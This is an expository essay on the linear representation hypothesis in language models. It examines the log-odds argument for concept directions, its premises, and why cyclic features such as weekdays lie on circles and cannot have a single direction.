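# Circular, multidimensional and magnitude-coded features and the limits of the log-odds argument for linear representations

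## Hidden states, output scores and three meanings of a linear feature

The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual form, is the conjecture that a neural network encodes each concept, such as grammatical gender or the mood of a film review, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. The idea goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models used to encode single words. In 2013 researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", suggesting that a single direction separated male from female words. The pattern proved inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on early tests of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.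 Interest still grew, by the survey's count, from two new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

Part of the case for the linear representation hypothesis rests on how a language model computes its output. The model applies a linear map to its last internal vector, then uses a fixed formula, the softmax, to turn the resulting scores into a probability for each possible next word. Several authors have taken this as a reason to expect single directions for concepts inside the model. Some later findings fit badly with that expectation. Language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, some features cannot be divided into one-dimensional parts, and small recurrent networks encode a token's position in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. Whether such findings contradict the argument depends on what "linear" means, and the literature uses the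 word in at least three ways.

### From hidden state to log-odds

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token and every layer it holds a vector of numbers called the hidden state, written h. Most current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, then revises it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's state to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token's state separately. Every layer takes its input from the state through a linear projection and adds its result back to the state. The state at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the results of all earlier layers,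 a running sum known as the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Only the addition in this design is linear. A perceptron layer adds a nonlinear function of its input, and the points it adds can lie on a curve, so the design alone does not imply the linear representation hypothesis.

At the top of the stack sits the output layer. It holds one unembedding vector, u_y, for each token y in the vocabulary. The hidden state that it reads directly is the final state. (Many models rescale the vector just before this step, by layer normalization; the final state is the vector after rescaling.) The dot product h · u_y, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, is the token's score, or logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

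P(y) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ_t exp(h · u_t),

where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary.

Suppose the final state has two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Monday" with unembedding vector (1.5, 0) and "Friday" with (0.5, 1). Their logits, which are the dot products of these vectors with h, are 3 and 2. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, "Monday" gets a probability of 0.73 and "Friday" 0.27. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 2.72, is 1. This is the log-odds of "Monday" against "Friday", and it equals the difference of the logits, 3 − 2. Adding a third token with a logit of 2.5 lowers the two probabilities to about 0.51 and 0.19, but their ratio stays at 2.72 because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total. The log-odds between two tokens therefore does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary, and it is a linear function of the final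 state, which is the starting point of the log-odds argument for concept directions.

An intermediate layer has no such direct tie to the output. Its state passes through further nonlinear computation before the output layer reads anything.

Recurrent networks, an older family, end in the same kind of output layer but build the hidden state differently. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h_t is the state at time step t, h_{t−1} is the previous state and x_t is the current input. A transformer's attention can draw on the stored states of all earlier tokens, but a recurrent network has only h_t. If the task is to repeat a sequence, as in the paper's experiments, this single vector has to hold the whole sequence when the input ends. While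 the network generates its answer, the output layer uses h_t directly to predict the next token, and the nonlinear update f turns h_t into the next state. This makes h_t a final state for the next token and something like an intermediate layer for all later ones.

### Probes and interventions

Most evidence about hidden states comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, a researcher trains a linear map, called a linear probe, to predict a chosen variable from hidden states. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, a weighted sum of the states' components can extract the variable.

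A linear probe's failure establishes less than its success, because the probe may have been trained on the wrong description of the feature. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of games. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% accuracy, so the board was linearly readable. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75%, which on its own could have been taken as evidence of a nonlinear code.

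A probe's success also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. In the comments under the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a reader proposed testing this by setting a network's weights by hand, so that none of them are dedicated to computing a certain combination of features, and seeing whether a probe can detect the combination anyway. Success can also be weaker or stronger. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes a feature whose presence and absence fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary from a feature that a weighted sum recovers with small error on every input. Small error makes a feature easy to use in further computation. Two neurons can read two such features, and the layer can pass on their "and" or their "or" in an equally readable form, which separation by a boundary alone does not guarantee.

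In an intervention, researchers change part of a hidden state during a run and record what happens to the output. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, moved a model's hidden state along a circle of weekdays or months and found that its answers changed predictably. Csordás and colleagues ran a network on two sequences, copied part of one hidden state into the other, and checked whether the output changed only at the intended positions. Success in such a test provides evidence, which a probe cannot, that the altered part affects behaviour. The rest of the state may still contain the same information. A large enough change may also produce a state that no ordinary input would, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it normally works.

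A failed intervention is ambiguous for a different reason. Most interventions replace what lies in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. If a network stores a variable in some other form, even a well-conducted search of linear subspaces will miss it.

### Three meanings of "linear"

A feature, in Lee and colleagues' broad sense, is any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or change in a hidden state. Calling a feature linear can mean any of the following.

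- (a) A concept has one direction. There is a single vector, the concept direction, along which the concept changes in the same way whatever the context.
- (b) A feature lives in its own linear subspace and adds to the others. The subspace may be a line, a plane or something larger, and the hidden state is the sum of what the features contribute.
- (c) A value can be read by a linear probe.

The popular statement of the hypothesis uses meaning (a). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made it precise for concepts with two values, using pairs such as "king" and "queen" that differ in one respect. In slides for a December 2023 workshop, Park and colleagues listed three notions then in use: the pairs share a direction, a linear function measures the concept, and adding a vector changes it. They noted that nobody had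 made clear how the three relate. Their theory connects them by choosing a particular way of measuring angles between vectors. This works for concepts that come in opposed pairs but, as Lee and colleagues point out, does not extend naturally to a feature with no opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers have found in a language model.

The additive picture in (b) is usually written for one-dimensional features. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) writes the hidden state as a sum Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is a unit vector for each feature and a_i is the feature's strength. The vectors need not be perpendicular. If they overlap somewhat, a model can hold more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named superposition. The phrase "its own subspace" therefore has to cover subspaces that overlap slightly.

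*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that (b) does not imply (c). Its setting has m features, of which at most k are active at once, stored additively in a state of d dimensions. If the decoder may be nonlinear, d can be as small as a constant multiple of k log(m/k). If a linear probe has to recover every feature with small error, d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows almost with the square of the number of active features. When d lies between these two bounds, a state can store the features as a sum, but linear probes cannot recover them all with small error.

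The vector that reads a feature from the state can differ from the vector that writes it, even when the probe is accurate. Suppose "cat" adds multiples of (1, 0) to the state and "happy" adds multiples of (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the state (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) correctly returns 2 for cat, and the probe (0, 1) correctly returns 3 for happy. Adding (1, 0) to the state makes the text more cat-like without changing the happy reading, whereas adding the cat probe would lower the happy reading by 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason. When the coordinates of the state change, a vector that shifts the state transforms by one rule and a vector that reads it by another, so treating them as the same object requires an extra assumption about lengths and angles. A successful probe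 is therefore weak evidence about which vector to add to change a feature.

Conversely, (c) can hold without (b). Suppose two features with values p and q produce the state (p, q, pq). Probes can read p and q exactly from the first two numbers, but the third depends on both at once, so the state is not a sum of a p-part and a q-part. Counting pq as a third feature would make the state additive again. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that, in general, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. A claim of type (b) therefore has content only once the features have been specified.

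### Strong and weak versions

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis by how many features they cover. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of the features they use as "atoms", Smith's word for directions in representation space. In the strong version, they represent all, or the vast majority, of their features this way. Both versions concern meaning (a). Smith judged the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative, because confirming many such directions is poor evidence that networks use nothing else.

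Later papers state the strong version more strictly. Lee and colleagues restate it as a claim about all features, and Csordás and colleagues as the claim that models learn only linear encodings. A single counterexample would refute either claim, even one from a tiny network trained on an artificial task. To refute Smith's claim about the "vast majority" of features, an opponent would have to show that exceptions are common. No counterexample can refute the weak version, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis, especially since finding a direction in one model guarantees nothing about other models.

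### Olah's account of multidimensional features

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, revisited the 2022 definition of features as directions in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), responding to work by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features. He conceded that the definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the mathematical claim was the one worth keeping. It requires composition as addition, meaning that the state for several features together is the sum of their separate contributions. It also requires intensity as scaling, meaning that a stronger presence of a feature multiplies its contribution by a larger number and changes nothing else.

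A feature can meet both conditions and still need a plane to represent it. If hues are arranged around a circle centred on the origin, moving outwards along the ray through a hue gives more of that hue, while moving around the circle gives a different one. Olah describes such a feature as something like an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features. A probe or an intervention aimed at one hue can still use a single direction, so the many successes of linear methods do not count against features of this kind. Yao and colleagues add that an invertible linear map carries planes to planes just as it carries lines to lines, so linearity alone gives no reason to prefer one-dimensional features.

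Olah gives up (a) as a general requirement and keeps (b), adding the scaling condition. He also considers a requirement close to (c), that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but leaves open whether this belongs in the definition. Engels and colleagues made a similar change when they retitled their paper, which first appeared in 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They dispute that every representation lies along a line, but they do not dispute that hidden states are sums.

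The scaling condition is easier to violate than it looks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises the case of a direction that encodes a coordinate, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling that coordinate gives a different cosine, or a number too large to be a cosine, rather than a stronger version of the same value. A network that used the size of a vector to mark a position in a sequence would break the condition in a similar way, even if its hidden state were a plain sum. Olah expected definitions in this area to change, but thought that multidimensional features would leave most interpretability work intact, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would send it "back to the drawing board".

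The output layer of a language model is linear and feeds a softmax, so the log-odds between any two tokens are a linear function of the final hidden state. It is much less clear whether this requires the network's earlier hidden states to have one direction for each concept, as in (a), separate subspaces for features that add, as in (b), or at least values that a linear probe can read, as in (c).

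## The log-odds argument for single directions and its premises

The case for single directions begins with the equality between log-odds and logit differences. If P(a|x) is the probability that a model assigns to token a after the text x, and h is the final state for that text, the difference between the logits of a and b can be written as a single dot product:

log [P(a|x) / P(b|x)] = (u_a − u_b) · h.

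The log-odds between two tokens therefore depend on the final state only through its dot product with one fixed vector, the difference between their unembedding vectors. This requires no assumption about the training data or the earlier layers, and it holds even for a network with random weights. It also holds for every pair of tokens, whether related like "queen" and "king" or unrelated like "queen" and "carpet". LLaMA-2, a family of Meta language models used in much of this research, has about 32,000 tokens and so roughly 512 million pairs. Each pair has its own difference vector, and the equation does not relate one pair's vector to another's.

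A concept such as gender involves many pairs of words. The equation gives one vector for "queen" against "king" and another for "woman" against "man", and gender has a single direction only if the two are parallel. Pooling the words doesn't usually give a single direction either, because the log-odds of all feminine words against all masculine words are the logarithm of a ratio of sums, which is usually a curved function of h. But if the unembedding vector of every feminine word equals that of its masculine partner plus the same vector v, then every term in the feminine sum is exp(v · h) times its masculine counterpart, and the log-odds for the whole group are exactly v · h. This regularity has to come from the language or from training, because the softmax does not guarantee it.

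### A definition based on word pairs

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues define a linear representation in terms of parallel differences. They treat a concept as a hidden variable with two values. The text influences this variable, which influences the next token. Switching only the variable from male to female turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". The concept has a linear representation in the output layer if there is one vector v such that u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and all other such differences are positive multiples of v.

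A theorem about probes follows. Given that the next token is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are α v · h, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A French pair such as "roi" and "reine" may have a different α but shares the vector v. The theorem assumes this common direction and derives a linear probe from it. Whether any concept has such a direction is an empirical question.

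Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Most came from a standard set of word analogies (verb and past tense, country and capital), and the rest were four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare words. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference extended along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these differences aligned with the shared direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

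They also changed the final state directly. After "Long live the", adding an increasing amount of a vector for gender made "queen" overtake "king" as the most likely next word. In a similar test, the log-odds of "King" against "king" stayed constant, as they should if capitalization is independent of gender. They also found that the vectors of unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under their chosen way of measuring angles. This finding is weaker evidence, since later work cited by Lee and colleagues shows that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

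A condition on probabilities can make the differences parallel. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution as concept-factorizable if the probability of each paired word is a product of two numbers, one for the concept's value and one for the rest of the word's meaning. For example, "queen" would get the probability of "female" times the probability of "monarch". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" then equal those of "woman" against "man" in any given context, though their shared value may vary between contexts. By the equation above, (u_queen − u_king) − (u_woman − u_man) has a dot product of zero with every final state. If the model's final states span the whole space, the two differences must be identical.

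The paper instead uses the condition to study interventions. Adding a probe's vector to the final state raises the probability of the target concept but can also shift probability to unrelated words. When the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains", the word "to" gained probability on the way. A correction that accounts for the geometry of the softmax largely avoided this. So even in the final state, a vector that can be used to read a feature may not change it without side effects.

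### Why training might produce parallel differences

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction to explain why a trained model would have parallel differences. The mathematical model has m hidden concepts, each either 0 or 1. Each combination of values has its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept. A text can settle some concepts and leave others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. With three concepts there are 8 tokens and 27 kinds of text, because a text can settle each concept as 0 or 1 or leave it open.

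The network in this model consists of two lookup tables. One holds a vector for each kind of text, and the other holds an unembedding vector for each token. A softmax over their dot products gives the token probabilities. Because there are no layers in between, each text's vector is a final state, and training can move it anywhere, regardless of how a real network would compute it.

Their Theorem 3 derives parallel differences from matching log-odds. Suppose the concepts are royalty and gender, the tokens are "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and a quarter of all tokens are feminine. The log-odds of male against female are then ln 3, or about 1.1. The theorem assumes that the trained model reproduces this value for both pairs in every text that leaves gender open. Both u_man − u_woman and u_king − u_queen then have a dot product of ln 3 with the vector of every such text. Subtracting one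 difference from the other therefore gives a vector orthogonal to all these text vectors, so the two differences have equal projections onto the subspace that the text vectors span.

The theorem does not constrain the differences outside that subspace, so Jiang and colleagues state it only after a projection that discards the part outside. The subspace excludes texts that determine gender because one word of each pair has a true probability of zero in those texts, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

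Matching log-odds is a strong assumption, which Jiang and colleagues justify for concepts that are statistically independent of one another. Even then, if a text rules out royalty, "king" and "queen" both have a true probability of zero. The data then define no ratio between them, but the theorem still requires the model to keep the ratio at three to one. The assumption can also fail when concepts are dependent. For example, if rulers are more often male than commoners are, the log-odds of gender vary with royalty. In an appendix, the paper gives a weaker result for this case. After a similar projection, the differences for one concept lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of other concepts directly linked to it. With n = 0 this is a line, and with n = 3 it can have up to eight dimensions. The bound therefore no longer guarantees a single direction, though it doesn't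 show that a trained model would use all eight.

Theorem 4 finds a different source of parallel differences in gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error. It concerns the texts that Theorem 3 had to leave out. After a text that settles gender as female, every masculine word should have a probability of zero, which would require infinite log-odds. Training can approach this only by making the difference vectors longer and longer. Jiang and colleagues isolate two texts with fixed vectors, f₁ for one that settles the concept as 1 and f₀ for one that settles it as 0. For each pair of tokens with difference vector Δ, the error to minimize is

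exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

Each training step adds some multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts some multiple of f₀. As Δ grows, its starting value matters less, and it turns towards the direction that separates the two texts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, which are the same for every pair of tokens. The differences for any two pairs therefore come to point the same way, and their cosine similarity tends to 1 (it would be 0 if they were perpendicular). In a further theorem, training also adjusts the text vectors, and from a suitable starting point f₁ − f₀ aligns with the token differences too. The paper acknowledges that both results cover one simplified part of the training problem.

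In simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated three to seven concepts with random dependencies, hid some of the values and trained the lookup tables to predict the full combination. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.97 among token differences, among text differences and between the two. Because the concepts depended on one another, Theorem 3's assumption did not generally hold, and they attribute the alignment to gradient descent.

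The alignment weakened when some combinations of concepts never occurred. With 12 concepts, the average was still 0.90 among token differences but fell to 0.55 among text differences. The authors suggest that training may have been too short for a problem of this size, or that the additional zero probabilities may have disturbed the alignment. Real languages lack a word for most combinations of concepts, so this version resembles them more closely than the one in which every combination can occur.

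Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2, comparing differences between texts with differences between tokens. For French and Spanish, they averaged the difference in the model's states over 150 sentences and their translations. This average aligned better with the token directions for languages than with those for unrelated concepts. They then used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". The average cosine similarity was 0.042 between matching text and token differences and 0.011 between mismatched ones. Jiang and colleagues regard the partial alignment as strong support for their theory, but the Winograd result shows a slight tendency at most, because both kinds of pairs were close to perpendicular, at nearly 88 and just over 89 degrees. They also note that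 abstract concepts may not fit into one dimension.

### The four premises

An argument from the softmax to one direction per concept needs more than the equation for token pairs. It rests on four premises.

- **P1.** The hidden state is the final state, which the softmax reads.
- **P2.** The concept is a two-valued contrast between output tokens.
- **P3.** The concept shifts the log-odds equally in every context.
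- **P4.** The distinction matters for the token that the model is predicting now.

Gender after "Long live the" satisfies all four at least roughly. Simple cases show what happens when one of them fails.

An example for P1 is a network that takes two coins as input and outputs "same" or "different". An intermediate layer holds the state (p, q), where each number is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The next layer multiplies them, so the final state is the single number pq. The log-odds of "same" against "different" are a multiple of pq, so the final state has a direction for the answer. In the intermediate state, "same" occupies two opposite corners of a square and "different" the other two, and no straight line separates them. Raising p moves the answer towards "same" when q is 1 and towards "different" when q is −1. The intermediate state therefore has no direction for the answer, although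 only one nonlinear step separates it from the final state. Lee and colleagues observe that both papers' theorems apply to the last layer by construction, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Researchers find many directions in intermediate layers, but the log-odds argument does not explain them.

P2 fails when a concept has three or more values. For example, if the unembedding vectors of the French, German and Spanish words for "year" ("année", "Jahr" and "año") lay on one line, one of them would lie between the other two. Its logit would then always fall between theirs, and the model could never make that word the most likely of the three. If each word can be the most likely in some context, the vectors must differ along at least two dimensions. Park and colleagues' experiment fits this, since it treats French–German, French–Spanish and German–Spanish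 as three separate concepts. The seven weekdays, which repeat in a cycle, are a harder case of the same kind.

Other concepts fail P2 because they have no suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example. It also raises the opposite problem, that one pair of tokens can match several concepts.

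"King" and "queen" illustrate this difficulty with P3. They differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces. After "In chess, the most powerful piece is the", a competent model should give "queen" a higher probability than "king", for reasons unrelated to gender. If u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man were both positive multiples of one vector, any final state that made "queen" more probable than "king" would also make "woman" more probable than "man", even though the chess sentence gives no reason for this. Park and colleagues expect the differences to be only approximately parallel. Their definition is also more lenient than P3, because it lets the shift for one pair be a fixed multiple of the shift for another. In LLaMA-2, the relation between a thing and its part does not meet even this looser requirement, perhaps because the difference between a bus and its seats has little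 in common with the differences between other things and their parts.

For P4, suppose a model has read "The queen" and is predicting the next word. Whether that word is "was" or "of" hardly depends on the monarch's gender. Gender matters later, when the model must choose between "her" and "his". At that point the softmax ties the choice to a direction in the final state, but it does not determine how the model represents gender before then.

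Both papers state most of these limits. Park and colleagues restrict themselves to two-valued concepts "for simplicity of exposition". Jiang and colleagues assume a one-to-one match between concept combinations and tokens for the same reason, and warn that it may not hold in real language models. Someone who predicts from their results that weekdays must lie along a single direction at every layer is no longer assuming P1 and P2, so the theorems would still hold if that prediction failed.

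### Theories for concepts with more than two values

Later theory has mainly relaxed P2. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 definition to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. It represents each of these features as a vector. A concept with several categories is represented as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or pyramid, which can need more than one dimension.

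Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with any finite number of values and drop the requirement that tokens reveal them completely. In their theory a text x makes each combination of concept values c₁, c₂, … more or less probable, and the final state is approximately

h ≈ A [log p(c₁|x), log p(c₂|x), …] + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The approximation requires, among other things, that the text and next token together nearly determine the concepts and that the unembedding vectors are sufficiently varied. If two texts differ in one concept only, the difference between their final states depends on how the log-probabilities of all that concept's values change. With two values, this reduces to movement along a single direction. With more, the state can move in different directions within a larger subspace, depending on which values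 gain and which lose. The theory thus keeps a linear map and gives up the general claim of one direction per concept. Liu and colleagues' experiments on language models do not test this part, because they reuse the 27 two-valued concepts from the 2023 paper.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits a linear map from the representations of lower-level concepts to those of the broader concepts they belong to. On Llama 3.1 8B, interventions along the resulting directions scored 0.56 on the paper's measure of causal effect, against 0.0014 for random directions. This is some evidence that linear structure can be useful for concepts with many values, not only for simple contrasts between two words.

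Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, keeps two-valued contrasts but combines them, describing a concept as a set of yes-or-no attributes. For example, a bird has feathers, lays eggs and can fly, and an eagle can also hunt. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and everything beyond the threshold along that direction has the attribute. A concept is then the region where all its attributes hold, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". The regions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them and a most specific one above them.

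Xiong tested the idea on three language models with words for animals, plants, food, events and mental processes, using last-layer states averaged over each word's tokens. GPT-4o, another language model, listed the attributes and decided which words had them. A direction and a threshold recovered these judgements with F1 scores of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions. F1 combines missed and false detections into one percentage. The scores measure how well the attributes can be read from the states, not whether the models use them, and GPT-4o's labels are an imperfect standard. In this theory, P2 applies to every attribute rather than to the concept as a whole. The theory covers a concept whose values differ by their place in an order or a cycle only if the concept is first turned into a list of yes-or-no attributes.

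## Why a repeating cycle of days has no single direction

Moving forward one day seven times leads from Monday back to Monday, but adding the same nonzero vector seven times never leads back to the starting point. "One day later" therefore cannot have a concept direction.

### The closure proof

Take a text such as "The shop opens on Monday" and write seven versions of it that differ only in the day. Choose a layer and a token, and let r_0 be the hidden state there for the Monday version, r_1 the state for Tuesday, and so on to r_6 for Sunday. Like Park and colleagues' definition, the one that Jiang and colleagues use fixes the direction of a concept's step but not its length. Applied to "one day later", it requires a vector v such that

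r_{k+1} − r_k = a_k v, with every a_k greater than zero,

where the step after Sunday leads back to r_0. Now add up the seven steps. On the left, each state occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. On the right, the total is (a_0 + a_1 + … + a_6) v. The sum in brackets is positive, so v must be zero, which makes all seven states identical. If the state differs at all between days, "one day later" has no concept direction.

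The proof assumes only that the same text always produces the same state, so it holds at every layer. The same algebra applies to the unembedding vectors, the twelve months and the hours on a clock. The days need not be evenly spaced, and the rest of the text does not matter, because anything it adds to all seven states cancels in the differences. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, built sets of seven versions like these from web text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding words mainly shifted all seven states together, and a shared shift leaves the steps between them unchanged.

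If some a_k may be negative, the days can lie on a line, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Each step from Monday through Sunday is then +1, and the step from Sunday back to Monday is −6, so adding v to Sunday gives position 7, where there is no day. A network could also keep a running count of days, in which next Monday has a higher number than this Monday. That count could have a direction because it never returns to its start, but the day of the week still could not have one.

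Even a two-valued concept has no single direction if it is described as a switch, because "change the gender" turns "king" into "queen" and "queen" back into "king". Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fixing an order, from 0 to 1, and treating the way back as the same step reversed. This approach does not work for seven days, because the step from Sunday to Monday is not the reverse of the step from Monday to Tuesday.

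A similar cancellation occurs in the probabilities. The theorem that Jiang and colleagues derive from matching log-odds assumes that a concept has the same log-odds for every pair of tokens. For the days, the pairs would be Tuesday against Monday, Wednesday against Tuesday, and so on to Monday against Sunday. These seven log-odds always add to zero. If they are all equal, each is zero, so the model must give every day the same probability after every text.

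### Seven days on a circle

A small example shows how the log-odds can be linear without a direction for "one day later". Let the final state and the seven unembedding vectors lie in a plane. Each u_k has length 1 and points at the angle 2πk/7, which places the days about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at 0. If h has length 5 and points at the angle θ, the logit of day k is

h · u_k = 5 cos(θ − 2πk/7).

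When h points at Monday, the logits are 5 for Monday, 3.12 for Tuesday and Sunday, −1.11 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −4.50 for Thursday and Friday. Over these seven tokens, the softmax gives Monday a probability of 0.76 and each of its neighbours 0.12. The other four days each get less than 0.002.

The log-odds equation holds for all 21 pairs of days. The log-odds of Tuesday against Monday are (u_1 − u_0) · h, and those of Wednesday against Tuesday are (u_2 − u_1) · h, both linear in h. But the second difference vector points about 51 degrees away from the first, and each further step turns by the same angle. After seven steps, the turns add up to a full circle and the vectors sum to zero, consistent with the closure proof.

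A vector that moves one day forward can therefore move another day backward. For example, h = 5u_4 points at Friday. Adding 5(u_1 − u_0), the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday, gives Thursday a probability of 0.80 and Friday 0.18. This happens because Friday lies directly opposite the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. A rotation by 51 degrees moves every day to the next. Since a rotation is a linear map, "one day later" is linear in that sense, but adding a fixed vector cannot produce it for every day.

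The question "Is it Monday?" does have a direction in this example. Adding u_0 to h raises Monday's logit by 1, while Tuesday's and Sunday's rise by only 0.62 and the others fall. Monday's logit therefore rises relative to every other day's, whatever the initial h. The same holds for u_1 and Tuesday, and for the other five vectors and their days. "Is it the weekend?" also has a direction, halfway between Saturday's and Sunday's. Researchers could thus find a working vector for each day and correctly conclude that each day has a direction, without having found one for the order of the days.

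Trained models partly resemble this example. Engels and colleagues found weekdays arranged in a circle inside two language models, and Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the same model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The model gave most of the probability to the correct day and most of the remainder to the neighbouring days. Days arranged in a plane could produce these probabilities, but so could arrangements with more dimensions.

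### How many dimensions the output needs

The number of dimensions that the seven unembedding vectors need depends on the predictions the model has to make. The table gives mathematical limits on what any arrangement of seven different vectors can achieve, not measurements of trained models. The limits assume an output layer without biases, which are fixed numbers that some models add to the logits.

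| Dimensions | Days that can be the most likely | Groups that can tie for first place, ahead of all other days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 7 | 7 of the 21 pairs |
| 3 | 7 | 15 of the 21 pairs |
| 4 or 5 | 7 | every pair, but not every group of three |
| 6 | 7 | every group |

In one dimension, the vectors of five days lie between those of the other two, so without biases these five can never be the most likely, like the middle one of three words for "year" on a line. The same limit applies to sequences that do not repeat, such as the alphabet. The closure proof does not rule out a direction for "one letter later", because that step does not return to its start, but on a line without biases only two letters could ever be the most likely. Wurgaft and colleagues found that letters and ages formed open curves close to the output layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas weekdays and months formed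 loops.

Adding a bias to each day's logit changes the result for one dimension. Suppose day k has the logit kh − k²/2, with Monday as day 0 and Sunday as day 6. Each day has the highest logit when h is closest to its number. But Sunday and Monday have equal logits only at h = 3, where Thursday's logit is the highest and theirs are the lowest. Every day can therefore have the highest logit, but Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends of the line even though they are adjacent in the week. This requires a model with output biases. Chang and McCallum (2022) note in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that BERT has them and GPT-2 does not.

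With more dimensions, the limits depend on the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A token whose vector lies inside the hull of the others can never be the most likely, because for any h a token at some corner of the hull has a higher logit. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for such tokens. They found some in 13 of the translation models, mostly rare or garbled tokens. They found none in the language models, so every weekday token in those models can be the most likely for some h.

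In a plane, the seven days can all be corners of a heptagon, and each has the highest logit when h points towards it. Two neighbouring days tie for the highest when h points midway between them. Monday and Wednesday cannot be the only two days tied for the highest, although that may be the right prediction after a text such as "Her course meets every Monday and Wednesday, and the next class is on". On the circle, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday, u_0 and u_2, add up to about 1.25 times Tuesday's vector, u_1. If Monday and Wednesday share a positive logit L, Tuesday's logit must therefore be about 1.6L. With h of length 5, Tuesday gets a probability of 0.76 and the other two get 0.12 each. (If L is negative, some other day has the highest logit, and if L is zero, all seven tie.) The same limit applies to any heptagon, because two corners can be the only ones tied for the highest logit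 only if an edge connects them.

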